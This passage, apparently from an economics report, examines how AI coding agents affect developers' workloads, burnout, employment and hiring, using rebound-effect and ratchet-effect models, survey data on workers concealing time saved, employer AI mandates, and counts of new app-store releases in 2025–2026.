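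Most other evidence on burnout is neutral or negative. DORA's 2025 survey found no clear link between AI use and burnout. But nearly eight in ten technology workers told TechEquity, a non-profit in Oakland, that AI had made their work more stressful, and most reported a heavier workload, according to *Les pros de la Tech affirment que l'IA est synonyme de plus*. Cawley (2026) reported in October, in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, that burnout was increasing, along with distrust of how AI might affect developers' jobs. Worry about losing a job can exhaust people without making them work longer, so a rise in burnout is poor evidence of longer hours.

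Developers don't seem to blame AI for their burnout. Harness' *Fast, Fragile, and Burned Out* (2026) found that more than half of 700 practitioners and managers reported frequent or constant burnout, but that the teams with the most burnout were among the most enthusiastic users of AI. AI might be wearing these teams out in ways they don't notice, much as Ye's interviewees enjoyed each prompt and felt the strain later. It is at least as likely that overworked teams are the quickest to adopt anything that promises to help.

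An average can also hide large effects in both directions. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that about half of the technology workers surveyed felt more capable and confident because of AI, while the other half felt less sure of their value. The survey was run through a popular newsletter, so the even split may not hold for the whole industry. But if AI relieves some developers and exhausts others, a survey that reports only the average could easily show no change in burnout.

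## When does cheaper software lead to more work in total?

Cheaper software leads to more work in total only if demand for software grows faster than developers' productivity. If developers produce 50% more per hour, total hours rise only if customers want more than 50% more software. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. In early 2026, the number of software developers in the United States was still rising, but coding jobs as a whole were growing more slowly than before ChatGPT.

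### Coal and the rebound effect

In 1865, Britain depended on coal and people feared it would run out. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines would make the problem worse, although some people hoped they would solve it. Monthly Review quotes his response to the idea that using fuel economically means using less: "The very contrary is the truth." He reasoned that an engine that burns less coal makes steam power cheaper, so factories use more of it and the economy expands, until the country burns more coal than before.

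Keynes later called Jevons's argument about Britain's coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), but the point about efficiency has lasted.

Economists now also use the word "rebound" for a weaker effect, in which extra use cancels only part of the saving. Suppose a factory burns 100 tons of coal a week, and its owner buys an engine that can do the same work with 60. He expects to save 40 tons, but power is now cheaper, so he runs more machines and saves less than that.

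- If he ends up burning 70 tons, he has lost 10 of the 40 tons he expected to save, a rebound of 25%.
- If he burns 100 tons, the rebound is 100% and he saves nothing.
- If he burns 120 tons, the rebound is 150%.

Total use rises only when the rebound is above 100%, which is what Jevons claimed for coal.

In software, the resource is developers' time. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) raised the possibility that the price of writing code would fall so far that many more customers would order custom software, raising demand for engineers.

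### When total hours rise

Let A be the factor by which output per hour rises, and assume that the price of software falls to 1/A of what it was. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is the percentage rise in the quantity customers want when the price falls by one percent. If ε is constant, then:

- the quantity of software customers want changes by a factor of A^ε
- the hours needed for each unit of software change by a factor of 1/A
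- total hours change by a factor of A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε−1)

Total hours therefore rise if ε is above one and fall if it is below one. For example, if a company's customers want 100 small features a week and each takes ten hours, the company needs 1,000 hours of work, or 25 developers working 40 hours each. If AI then raises output per hour by half, each feature takes 6.7 hours. With an ε of 0.5, customers now want 122 features a week, which take 816 hours. With an ε of 1.5, they want 184, which take 1,225 hours.

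| Elasticity (ε) | Features wanted, A = 1.5 | Total hours, A = 1.5 | Total hours, A = 1.2 | Total hours, A = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −9% | −2% |
| 1 | +50% | No change | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% | +10% | +2% |

Because A has to measure finished software rather than code, a reasonable guess for its value at the average firm that adopted agents in 2025 is only 1.04 to 1.07. With a gain that small, total hours barely change whether or not demand is elastic, as the last column shows. A change in interest rates could easily hide the effect.

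The formula also assumes that customers get the whole saving. Say output per hour rises by 50% but the price falls by only 20%, because the company keeps some of the gain as profit and spends some on AI subscriptions. Even if ε is 1.5, customers want only 40% more software, and total hours fall by 7%.

The result concerns total hours across all workers, not the length of each person's week. The company that needs 1,225 hours could hire six more developers and keep everyone at about 40 hours, or keep its 25 developers and have each work 49. The company that needs only 816 hours could cut its staff to 18 and have them work 45 hours each, so total work would fall while the remaining developers worked longer. People often use "Jevons effect" loosely to mean that managers expect more from a team once it has better tools, but expectations of each developer can rise whether total hours go up or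 down. For the same reason, the evidence that individual developers' hours have changed little doesn't show what happens to the total.

### Is there enough unbuilt software?

Whether demand for software is elastic depends on how many projects are almost worth building. If AI cuts the hours needed to build a feature by a third, a company's total hours rise only if, for every ten features it already builds, more than five others of the same size become worth building.

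Companies probably have many projects they would start if software cost less to build. The internal dashboard that would have taken 60 hours by hand is typical of tools that companies would like but can't justify. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that demand for software is highly price elastic and nowhere near a ceiling. They point out that nearly all office work benefits from software, and that people now use AI to create one-off tools that weren't worth making before.

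A one-off tool may add very little work for developers, though. If an accountant gets an agent to write a program in ten minutes, the amount of software grows without adding to developers' hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to keep most of the serious work, because the hard part is making good decisions and being accountable for the result. They note that people also expected FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL to open programming to everyone, which never happened.

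Budgets could limit demand. If the price of software falls to 1/A of its old level, customers' total spending on it changes by a factor of A^(ε−1), just as hours do. So for hours to rise by 22%, customers have to spend 22% more on software and take that money from something else. A company that gives its software department the same budget every year has an elasticity of exactly one, so it gets more software for its money without needing more hours of work.

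Users' attention is limited too. A customer who can already export a report to PDF doesn't need a second way to do it, and every extra button makes the others a little harder to find. There seems to be no good survey of the size of companies' backlogs, or of how much of that work would be worth doing at two thirds of the cost.

Past growth offers some indirect evidence. Bessen (2026) calculates in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output, adjusted for price changes, grew even faster, by about 9.3% a year. Bessen concludes that demand has been elastic enough to create jobs.

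He doesn't estimate an elasticity, and his figures aren't enough to determine one. If falling prices explained all the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5, since 1.06^1.5 ≈ 1.09. But people also wanted more software because they bought smartphones and started shopping online. If changes like these would have raised demand by 5% a year at constant prices, the elasticity is only about 0.7. In that case, productivity growth on its own would have reduced the number of developers, but the other changes more than offset that reduction.

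### Cloth, steel and cars

Even if demand for software is elastic now, it may not stay that way. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. In each, automation created jobs at first because demand was highly elastic, and destroyed them later because people already had most of what they wanted.

Cloth is a clear example of a lower price leading to more work in total. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, and its price fell sharply. People bought so much more cloth that textile employment kept growing for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price drops no longer led them to buy much more.

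The same thing could happen with software, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies might want about 90 tools, of which a few are very valuable, most are moderately valuable and some are barely useful. The time needed to build one falls by about a third at each step.

| Hours per tool | Tools worth building | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 75 | 3,000 |
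| 27 | 85 | 2,295 |

The first improvement more than triples total work because it makes 40 more tools worthwhile. The last improvement makes only ten more worthwhile, and total work falls by almost a quarter. A developer who had seen only the first improvement would expect further improvements to keep creating jobs.

Nobody knows whether cheaper software will lead to more work in total. The history in Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* looks fairly encouraging, because employment in the three industries it studies grew for more decades than it fell. Programming has been an occupation in the United States only since about 1950, so it could have decades of growth left. But if AI cuts the cost of software much faster than looms cut the cost of cloth, demand could reach its limit much sooner.

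The three industries may also be unusual, since an industry is more likely to become huge if demand for its product was elastic to begin with. In farming, by contrast, machines eliminated most jobs because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people can eat only so much. They think software is different because the amount of it has already grown a millionfold.

### Developer jobs and vacancies in 2026

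The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released, according to Bessen. Official statistics that define the occupation differently give lower totals, so growth rates are safer to compare than totals.

Employment growth looks weaker in a broader group of jobs. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) covers about 5.7 million "coders", a group that includes programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists along with software developers. The number of coders grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown only about 1% a year since.

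Some of that slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders grew more slowly. To allow for this, Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how many coders there would be if they had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. Since November 2022, the actual number of coders has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than that estimate, which adds up to a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs.

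Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of those workers probably found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve more coding. Other things also changed in 2022, including a tax rule that made software development more expensive. When they made their definition of a coder about 25% broader or narrower, roughly half of the estimates lost statistical significance.

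US job postings for software developers have partly recovered. They rose by almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in postings over the year to May 2026, which Indeed interprets as a sign that employers want experienced people who can work with AI. But in a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that senior roles already made up 69.3% of all software development postings early in the year. If both analyses define "senior" in the same way, the recovery has hardly changed the share of senior roles.

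More recent data are less encouraging. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that tech companies' openings for engineers grew by 15% in 2025 but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when they were below their March level. Hiring has fallen every year since 2022. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired at the peak.

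So companies have been advertising more jobs and filling fewer. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to hire. Employers may also have become choosier, or less serious about some of the jobs they advertise. Norway has a similar mismatch. *Kraftig økning av arbeidsledige IT-folk* (Eliassen, 2026) reports that IT vacancies have risen, but that the number of people looking for IT work has also risen sharply, to 3,188 in October.

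Employment data doesn't measure the elasticity of demand for software, because employment also depends on interest rates, taxes and the wider economy. Unemployment has risen for workers in general. Between 2022 and 2026, it rose by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, also found little sign in job postings of a separate fall in demand for workers caused by AI.

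### The case for growth and the case for decline

Economists who expect growth can point to the period from 2003 to 2025, when output per developer rose by 150% and companies still hired more developers. Bessen doubts that another 50% increase from AI would lead companies to hire fewer. He also thinks that, for the near future, people will have to design new products and check that the software does what it should. Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, told a conference that demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Fortune (2026).

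Narayanan and Kapoor add that few companies have blamed AI for layoffs on official forms. New York State asks employers about AI when they give notice of mass layoffs, and in the first year, none of the more than 160 companies that gave notice ticked the box for AI. Companies may have reasons not to tick it, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI would show up in slower hiring rather than in layoffs.

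The US government expects developer jobs to grow, but more slowly than it previously forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 10% more developer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, compared with 3% for all occupations. The previous projection, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* reproduces, was 16% growth from 2024 to 2034.

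There is evidence for a lasting fall in developer employment, though it is hard to find an economist who forecasts one. The strongest evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which studied 5,425 large companies that used GitHub's business service. Each company had a contract review date set before GitHub launched the business version of Copilot, and the review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. Companies with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

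Twelve months after a review, a company was 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot, and its technical hiring was about 8% lower. If the whole fall came from companies that adopted because of the review, Copilot cut their technical hiring by 36%, though the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3% to 65%. Departures didn't change, and Raymond and Dillon found no detectable effect on the number of technical staff after a year. That fits Chen and Stratton's finding that agents had no effect on firms' total employment. If slower hiring lasted, however, it would eventually shrink the workforce.

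Hiring of junior software engineers fell even more, by an estimated 45%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of people and also found that employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

A fall in hiring at large companies doesn't necessarily mean fewer developers overall, because the people they didn't hire may have joined smaller companies or started their own. Demand may also take time to respond, since companies have to think of new products before they can hire people to build them. For this reason, Crane and Soto think employment is more likely to rise in the long run than in the short run.

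Developers also face their biggest risk in the long run, when AI could replace them instead of making them more productive. The formula doesn't account for this. With A at 100 and ε at 1.5, it gives ten times as many hours of work, but a tool that made one developer as productive as a hundred could probably do most jobs without her. Bessen accepts that employment could fall if companies could produce software without any human labor. Developers would then have less to do even if customers wanted far more software than they do today.

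## Why do employers and developers expect more once tools improve?

Employers seem to expect more mainly because they believe AI has made developers faster, and some raised their targets before anyone had measured a gain. Competition between colleagues and between companies probably adds to the pressure, and developers also raise their own standards. The evidence that expectations have risen is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

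Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software consultancy Adaptavist. Of those surveyed, 60% said they were being asked to do more with fewer resources because of expectations about AI. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, complained that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they were assigning more work with less time to do it.

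Not all workers report a heavier workload after their company adopts AI. In a survey of 1,250 US corporate workers, 31% said their workload had increased since their company introduced AI and 16% said it had decreased, according to the Journal of Accountancy. About half reported neither.

### When the target follows the output

The ratchet effect occurs when good results become the minimum target for the next period. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed it as a problem of economic planning. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, a factory manager who does well makes his next target harder to meet.

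Suppose a software team ships 10 features a quarter, exactly meeting its target, and earns a $1,000 bonus for each feature above the target. A new tool lets the team ship 13 in the same hours. The team's manager sets each quarter's target equal to the previous quarter's output.

- If the team ships 13, it earns $3,000 once. From then on its target is 13, so it works as many hours as it did before it had the tool and earns no bonus.
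- If the team keeps shipping 10, it earns no bonus but needs only 10/13 of its time. That frees about 23% of the quarter, or three weeks out of 13.

If the team ships 13 features, it gives up 12 weeks of free time in the first year for $3,000, and another 12 weeks in every later year for no extra money. Many teams would rather not tell their employer that they can ship that many.

Even one unusually good quarter hardly pays. If the team ships one extra feature and then returns to normal, it earns $1,000 now but falls one short of its new target next quarter. If falling short costs as much as beating the target earns, the team gains only by having the money three months earlier. More generally:

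value of one extra feature = bonus × r/(r + λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the share of any surplus that the manager adds to the next target, and r is the rate at which the team discounts money received a quarter later. With λ at 1 and r at 10%, the $1,000 bonus is worth about $91. If the manager adds a tenth of the surplus, it is worth $500. The bonus is also worth more to people who expect to leave soon, because somebody else will have to meet the higher target.

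A team might not believe a manager who promises not to raise the target. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain why such promises are hard to make. Contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every situation, so organisations leave many decisions to people's discretion, and those people can then use whatever they have learned. A new manager who learns that the team once shipped 13 features may not feel bound by her predecessor's promise.

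Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, found strong evidence that senior managers' targets rise after good results, based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, so the higher targets did not seem to leave them worse off for good results. In the example, the team might ship 13 features and then get a target of 11. The tendency towards easier targets was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, as Laffont and Tirole's argument suggests. Developers may have less power than executives to negotiate their targets, so they could fare worse.

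Competition for workers can also protect them. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments in which workers held back a lot of output when employers did not compete for them. When employers did compete, workers almost stopped holding back, whether the market favoured firms or workers. So developers may still have some protection despite the weak hiring of 2026. But a threat to leave works only if another employer can recognise how productive a developer is, which is hard when most of her code is private.

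### Do workers hide the time they save?

If the ratchet effect is strong, workers should hide how much time AI saves them. Some do, though often for other reasons.

The software company Ivanti surveyed more than 6,000 office workers and 1,200 IT and security professionals in February 2025. Its report, *Reshaping Flexible Work* (2025), found that 52% of office workers agreed that "When I work more efficiently, my employer gives me more work," and that 32% of those who used generative AI at work kept it secret. But EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports that only 30% of the people hiding their AI use said they did so because their boss might give them more work. That is about one in ten AI users (30% of 32%). Others feared for their jobs or worried that people would question their ability.

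Estimates of how many employees hide their use of AI vary widely. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57% of employees hide it and present AI's work as their own. In a spring 2026 survey of 1,006 US office workers, Atlassian found that nearly 80% were entirely open about AI with their managers and colleagues. The countries and questions differed, and using AI may have become more acceptable in the year or so between the surveys.

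Developers can be open about using AI without revealing how much time it saves, though. A developer can tell her manager that she used Claude Code on the PDF button without mentioning that it took her three hours instead of six. She may not see this as hiding anything. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of workers' own accounts, found that when AI changed how they worked but not what they delivered, they could describe the change as efficiency rather than concealment.

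A February survey of 1,000 full-time US workers by Novorésumé (2026), a website for writing CVs, tests more directly whether people finish early and keep the time. Of those who used AI at work, 47% had used it to finish tasks early and then spent paid hours on personal activities, but only 13% did so regularly, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026).

Some developers save far more time than that. Noah Olson, the software engineer at a small roofing company in Ohio, cut his working week from about 40 hours to 20 by giving his tasks to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, and spent the freed hours on Reddit and YouTube. Entrepreneur's *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* reports that he didn't tell his employer. The company may have had nobody else who could judge how long his tasks should take. On a larger development team, teammates who use the same tools would have a better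 idea.

The best evidence that workers keep some of the time AI saves comes from *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, by the Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026). They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Recent users of AI said it had reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent most of the saved time on leisure during the working day.

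In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, by contrast, few users said they took the time they saved as leisure. The Danish question was more direct, whereas Suh and Oh infer leisure partly from the missing link between time saved and output. Noisy answers can hide a real link, and Suh and Oh's output data look noisy, with 36% of users reporting that their output had fallen. However, workers may be reluctant to admit to taking breaks, and in Korea those who saved time tended to be more satisfied even when their output was flat.

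Either way, the average worker in these surveys is hiding far less than the 23% in the example. If developers are hiding that much, these surveys could easily miss it because they cover the general workforce.

### Competition between colleagues

Developers may also work harder to keep up with each other. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied a similar problem in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote junior lawyers who will keep working hard. They can't directly observe who will, so they look at how many hours each one bills.

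Suppose some junior lawyers are happy to work 50 hours a week and others would rather work 40. If the partners promote people who work 50, some of those who prefer 40 will work 50 until they make partner. The lawyers who are happy with 50 then have to work 60 to stand out. Everyone who wants a promotion, including them, works longer than they would like. Landers and colleagues found evidence of such a rat race in data from two firms.

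*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* argues that heavy workloads help law firms find out sooner who would make a good partner. If so, some of the long hours that junior lawyers work serve a purpose.

Something similar could happen with output at software companies, even though most don't bill customers for each developer's hours. If AI lets everyone on a team ship 13 features, shipping 13 no longer makes anyone stand out, and an ambitious developer might work in the evenings to ship 15. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside usual hours rose, which fits this explanation. But the company had also set an ambitious target, and the data can't separate pressure from that target from competition between developers.

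Workers seem to see AI as a way to get ahead of colleagues. In Ivanti's survey, 36% of those hiding their AI use said they liked having a "secret advantage", the most common reason given. The advantage lasts only until their colleagues learn to use the same tools.

They also have reason to worry about looking lazy. Atlassian showed 961 US office workers the same email summarising a business proposal, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those who were told rated the author as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the author for an important project. The ratings were slightly better if the author had used AI to support the team and the client rather than to save time. In workplaces that celebrated AI, the author was rated almost no lazier for using it.

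If colleagues judge developers in the same way, someone who finishes the PDF button by lunchtime has a reason to start another feature instead of going home. But colleagues may judge developers differently, because code is very different from an email and technology companies are among the workplaces most likely to celebrate AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers' fear of falling behind their colleagues has made them work longer since AI arrived. That fear could plausibly explain some of the evening work, especially where people expect layoffs.

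### Competition between companies

The "agricultural treadmill", described by the economist Willard Cochrane in 1958, is a well-known model of companies that have to improve just to stay where they are. According to Weltagrarbericht, a website about an international assessment of agriculture, farmers who adopt a better technology early make extra profit because prices haven't fallen yet. As others adopt it, production rises and prices start to fall. The remaining farmers then earn less, so they have to adopt it too or eventually give up.

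Demand for food grows, but supply usually grows faster, so prices fall in the long run, according to *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005).

American farming history supports part of this model. Gardner (2006) writes in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* that the country produced seven times as much as in 1900 with a third of the farm labor, while real prices fell by half. But the farms that survived were far richer than before. Output per worker rose about 21-fold, so even at half the price, each worker produced roughly ten times as much value, before the cost of machinery and other supplies. Consumers and the remaining farmers each got a large share of the gain, while many others left farming.

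In software, customers may receive the gain from better tools as extra features instead of lower prices. Suppose ten companies sell similar invoicing apps for $20 a month, and each ships 10 features a quarter. One adopts AI, ships 13 and wins customers from the others. Once all ten ship 13, none has an advantage. Customers get better apps for the same $20, and a company that went back to 10 features would lose customers.

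This explains why a company might not let its developers keep shipping 10 features and take three weeks off. It doesn't explain longer hours, because the developers can ship 13 in the same time as before. Total hours across the industry could rise or fall, depending on how much demand for software grows as it gets cheaper.

Software companies are also less exposed to competition than farmers. Buyers can switch easily between farmers because their wheat is much the same, but a customer with years of invoices in one app won't switch for a slightly better export button. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed work after firms adopted agents, so most companies probably aren't facing rivals that ship 30% more features. Executives may be raising targets because they fear falling behind rivals. That fear could affect developers in the same way as real competition, at least for a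 while.

### Higher standards without a boss

People can also come to expect more of themselves, as the history of housework suggests. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did about 55 hours of housework a week in the 1960s, up from 52 in the 1920s. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators had become common in between.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that new household technology saved housewives less time than one might think. Families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes, and much of the work that the technology eliminated had belonged to servants, husbands and children.

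Later researchers questioned how well these figures measure the effect of appliances. As more women took paid jobs, those who stayed at home were increasingly women with young children and a lot of housework. The average for women at home could therefore stay the same even if appliances saved each of them time. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that the time all American women of prime working age spent on work at home fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Part of that fall came from women moving into paid work. Rising standards probably used up much of the time that appliances saved, but it would be wrong to conclude that appliances saved none.

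Something similar may be happening to system administrators. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) found that they judged themselves against the speed of AI even when they worked by hand. A task that took one of them a full day could take 15 to 30 minutes with AI, so doing it by hand felt frustratingly slow. The administrators also spent a lot of time refining AI's output, but people mostly didn't see this work when they judged productivity, so a task might look like 15 minutes of work when it had taken longer.

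Their organisations soon treated the faster speed as normal too, so these administrators weren't judging themselves in isolation. Similarly, employees at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied didn't have to use AI, but they still had managers and colleagues to impress. A better test would be to follow self-employed developers or hobbyists, who could stop early without disappointing a boss.

Higher standards can also be good for users. If a developer saves three hours on the PDF button and spends two of them testing it with wide tables, she has done more work, but fewer customers will get broken reports. Atlassian (2025) found that developers were using the time AI saved them to improve code, build new features and write documentation. A company that counts only features would miss the better code and documentation.

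### What employers have demanded

Several well-known employers raised their expectations in 2025 without waiting for proof that their own staff had become faster. In April, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, published a memo telling staff that effective use of AI was "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, as He and colleagues note. Lütke also told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more people, and made AI use part of performance reviews. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

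In May 2025, the New York Times reported that some engineers at Amazon said managers had raised their output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. One said his team was about half the size it had been a year earlier but had to produce roughly the same amount of code. These individual accounts don't show how common such targets were across Amazon.

Lütke's hiring rule assumes that AI can do the work unless a team shows otherwise. This differs from the ratchet effect, in which a boss raises the target after seeing a good result. A team can't avoid this pressure by hiding its gains. If anything, hiding them leaves it worse off, because it still has to meet the higher expectations but gets no credit for doing so.

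The best-documented target comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the chief technology officer sent an email in June 2025 announcing a goal of doubling merged pull requests. The company reached it in the tenth month, but output barely changed when the target was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. So the target probably helped mainly by getting people to adopt the tools, if it helped at all.

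The added pull requests were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes, so developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests that quality hadn't collapsed. Other companies would probably find such a target harder to reach, because this one gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools. The study ends in April 2026, so it doesn't show whether the company raised the target after developers met it.

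By late 2026, many employers were also measuring how much developers used AI. In Adaptavist's survey, 58% of developers said AI use was becoming a formal measure of their performance, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work. More than a third worried they could lose their job if they didn't use it.

A target for AI use rewards people for exaggerating, which is the opposite of the effect the ratchet theory predicts. In the same survey, 52% of developers said they used AI more than necessary to meet their employer's expectations. Macao News reports that another survey, by the recruitment company Howdy, found that 16% of workers sometimes pretended to use AI, partly because of pressure from management. A manager who sees high AI use might conclude that the tools are saving a lot of time and raise the output target as well.

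### Letting developers keep some of the gain

Few employers seem to have used the time AI saves to shorten working hours. Convictional, a small software company, moved to a four-day week without cutting pay in 2025, and its chief executive credited AI. The head of a small company can make that decision quickly, without having to persuade a large management team. A single case can't show whether the company could have managed the shorter week without AI.

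Better evidence on shorter weeks comes from before coding agents. In a British trial in 2022, 61 employers reduced working time without reducing pay, and at least 56 of them continued afterwards. They had volunteered, so they were probably the employers best suited to it. The trial still suggests that it helps if the employer changes the hours for everyone. A developer who takes Fridays off on her own might look less committed than her colleagues, but not if the whole company is closed.

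Most employers don't seem to have made any such decision. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 workers by the consultancy BCG, found that many employers give their staff little or no guidance on what to do with the time they save. Without guidance, developers may fill the time with whatever work is easiest to notice, such as another pull request.

An employer that wants to hear about gains could also change how it sets targets. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analysed a Soviet reform that let each enterprise choose its own target. The enterprise earned more for each unit it had promised than for each unit above the target, and lost even more for each promised unit it failed to deliver.

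Applied to the software team, the scheme might start from a target of 10 features and pay $1,000 for each additional feature the team promises. It might pay $600 for each feature beyond the promise and deduct $1,500 for each one the team fails to ship. If the team can ship 13:

| Features promised | Features shipped | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | $1,800 |
| 13 | 13 | $3,000 |
| 15 | 13 | $2,000 |

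The team does best by telling the truth, but it will still hold back if its manager uses this quarter's 13 features as next quarter's starting point. Weitzman recognised this problem and thought the Soviet scheme reduced it because planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years.

Five years is far too long for software, but even one year would help a lot. If the manager kept the starting point at 10 features for four quarters, the team could earn $12,000 by shipping 13 features each quarter, instead of $3,000 once. It could also ship 11 or 12 and take some of the gain as time off. The employer would have to keep its promise not to raise the starting point at the end of each quarter, even after seeing how much the team could do.

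## Are more new apps appearing, and do people use them?

Far more new apps are appearing than before coding agents arrived, especially on Apple's App Store, but app downloads have risen only slightly. Most new iPhone apps get very few ratings in their first three months. Users may still have benefited, because these measures of use are crude and a lot of new software never enters an app store.

### Judge's question

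In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), Mike Judge charted new software releases and described the trends as "flat at best". He argued that if AI had made developers as productive as many of them claimed, there should have been a flood of shovelware, which is software turned out in bulk with little care for quality, such as 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam, the largest store for PC games. He concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

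Judge had been an early fan of AI coding tools, but METR's early-2025 trial made him doubt his impressions. For six weeks he flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task. His median slowdown with AI was 21%, though the difference could easily have been chance. He calculated that he would need another four months of data to be sure of any effect.

Judge published his post in September 2025, but much of his data stopped around March or April, as Justin Searls objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* (2025). GitHub launched the first widely used coding agent in late February, so a developer who tried it immediately had only a month or two to build an app, get it approved and publish it before Judge's charts ended.

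Few developers were using agents at that point. Searls spoke to a manager whose team had unlimited access to Anthropic's AI, and none of the developers used it in August. Suppose one in ten developers had started using an interactive agent by April and each published 20% more releases, the average gain that Demirer and colleagues later found. Total releases would have risen by 2%, too little to notice on a chart.

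Judge's charts were a fairer test of autocomplete, which had been around since 2022. They are evidence against the claim that autocomplete made most developers several times as productive at shipping software. But they can't rule out the roughly 10% gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimate, because the number of new iPhone apps had been falling for years for other reasons.

Searls also thought Judge was asking the wrong question, since AI could greatly help some developers without producing a visible boom. He had just built a small program with about three hours of his own attention. He estimated it would have taken weeks by hand, so he wouldn't have built it without AI. Searls saved time, but one person's estimate for one program can't show how common such savings are.

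### New apps since early 2025

Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps that appeared each month in several marketplaces. They used repeated snapshots of each store because stores delete old apps, so a single snapshot would make recent growth look faster than it was.

| Marketplace | Earlier new apps per month | New apps per month at the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) |
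| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |

Apple's store is the only one where new apps clearly jumped when agents arrived. New Android apps on Google Play have recovered recently, but only to half their mid-2020 level of over 120,000 a month. New Chrome extensions started to increase in 2024, before agents. Demirer and colleagues suggest that autocomplete may have been enough to help with extensions, which are simpler than mobile apps. They found no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, perhaps because its developers use AI less.

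The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates a similar rise for Apple. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800, up 84% from a year earlier. *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at about 560,000, double the year before. That leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, or 108,000 a month, so growth was still speeding up in the spring. There seem to be no published counts for the second half of 2026 yet.

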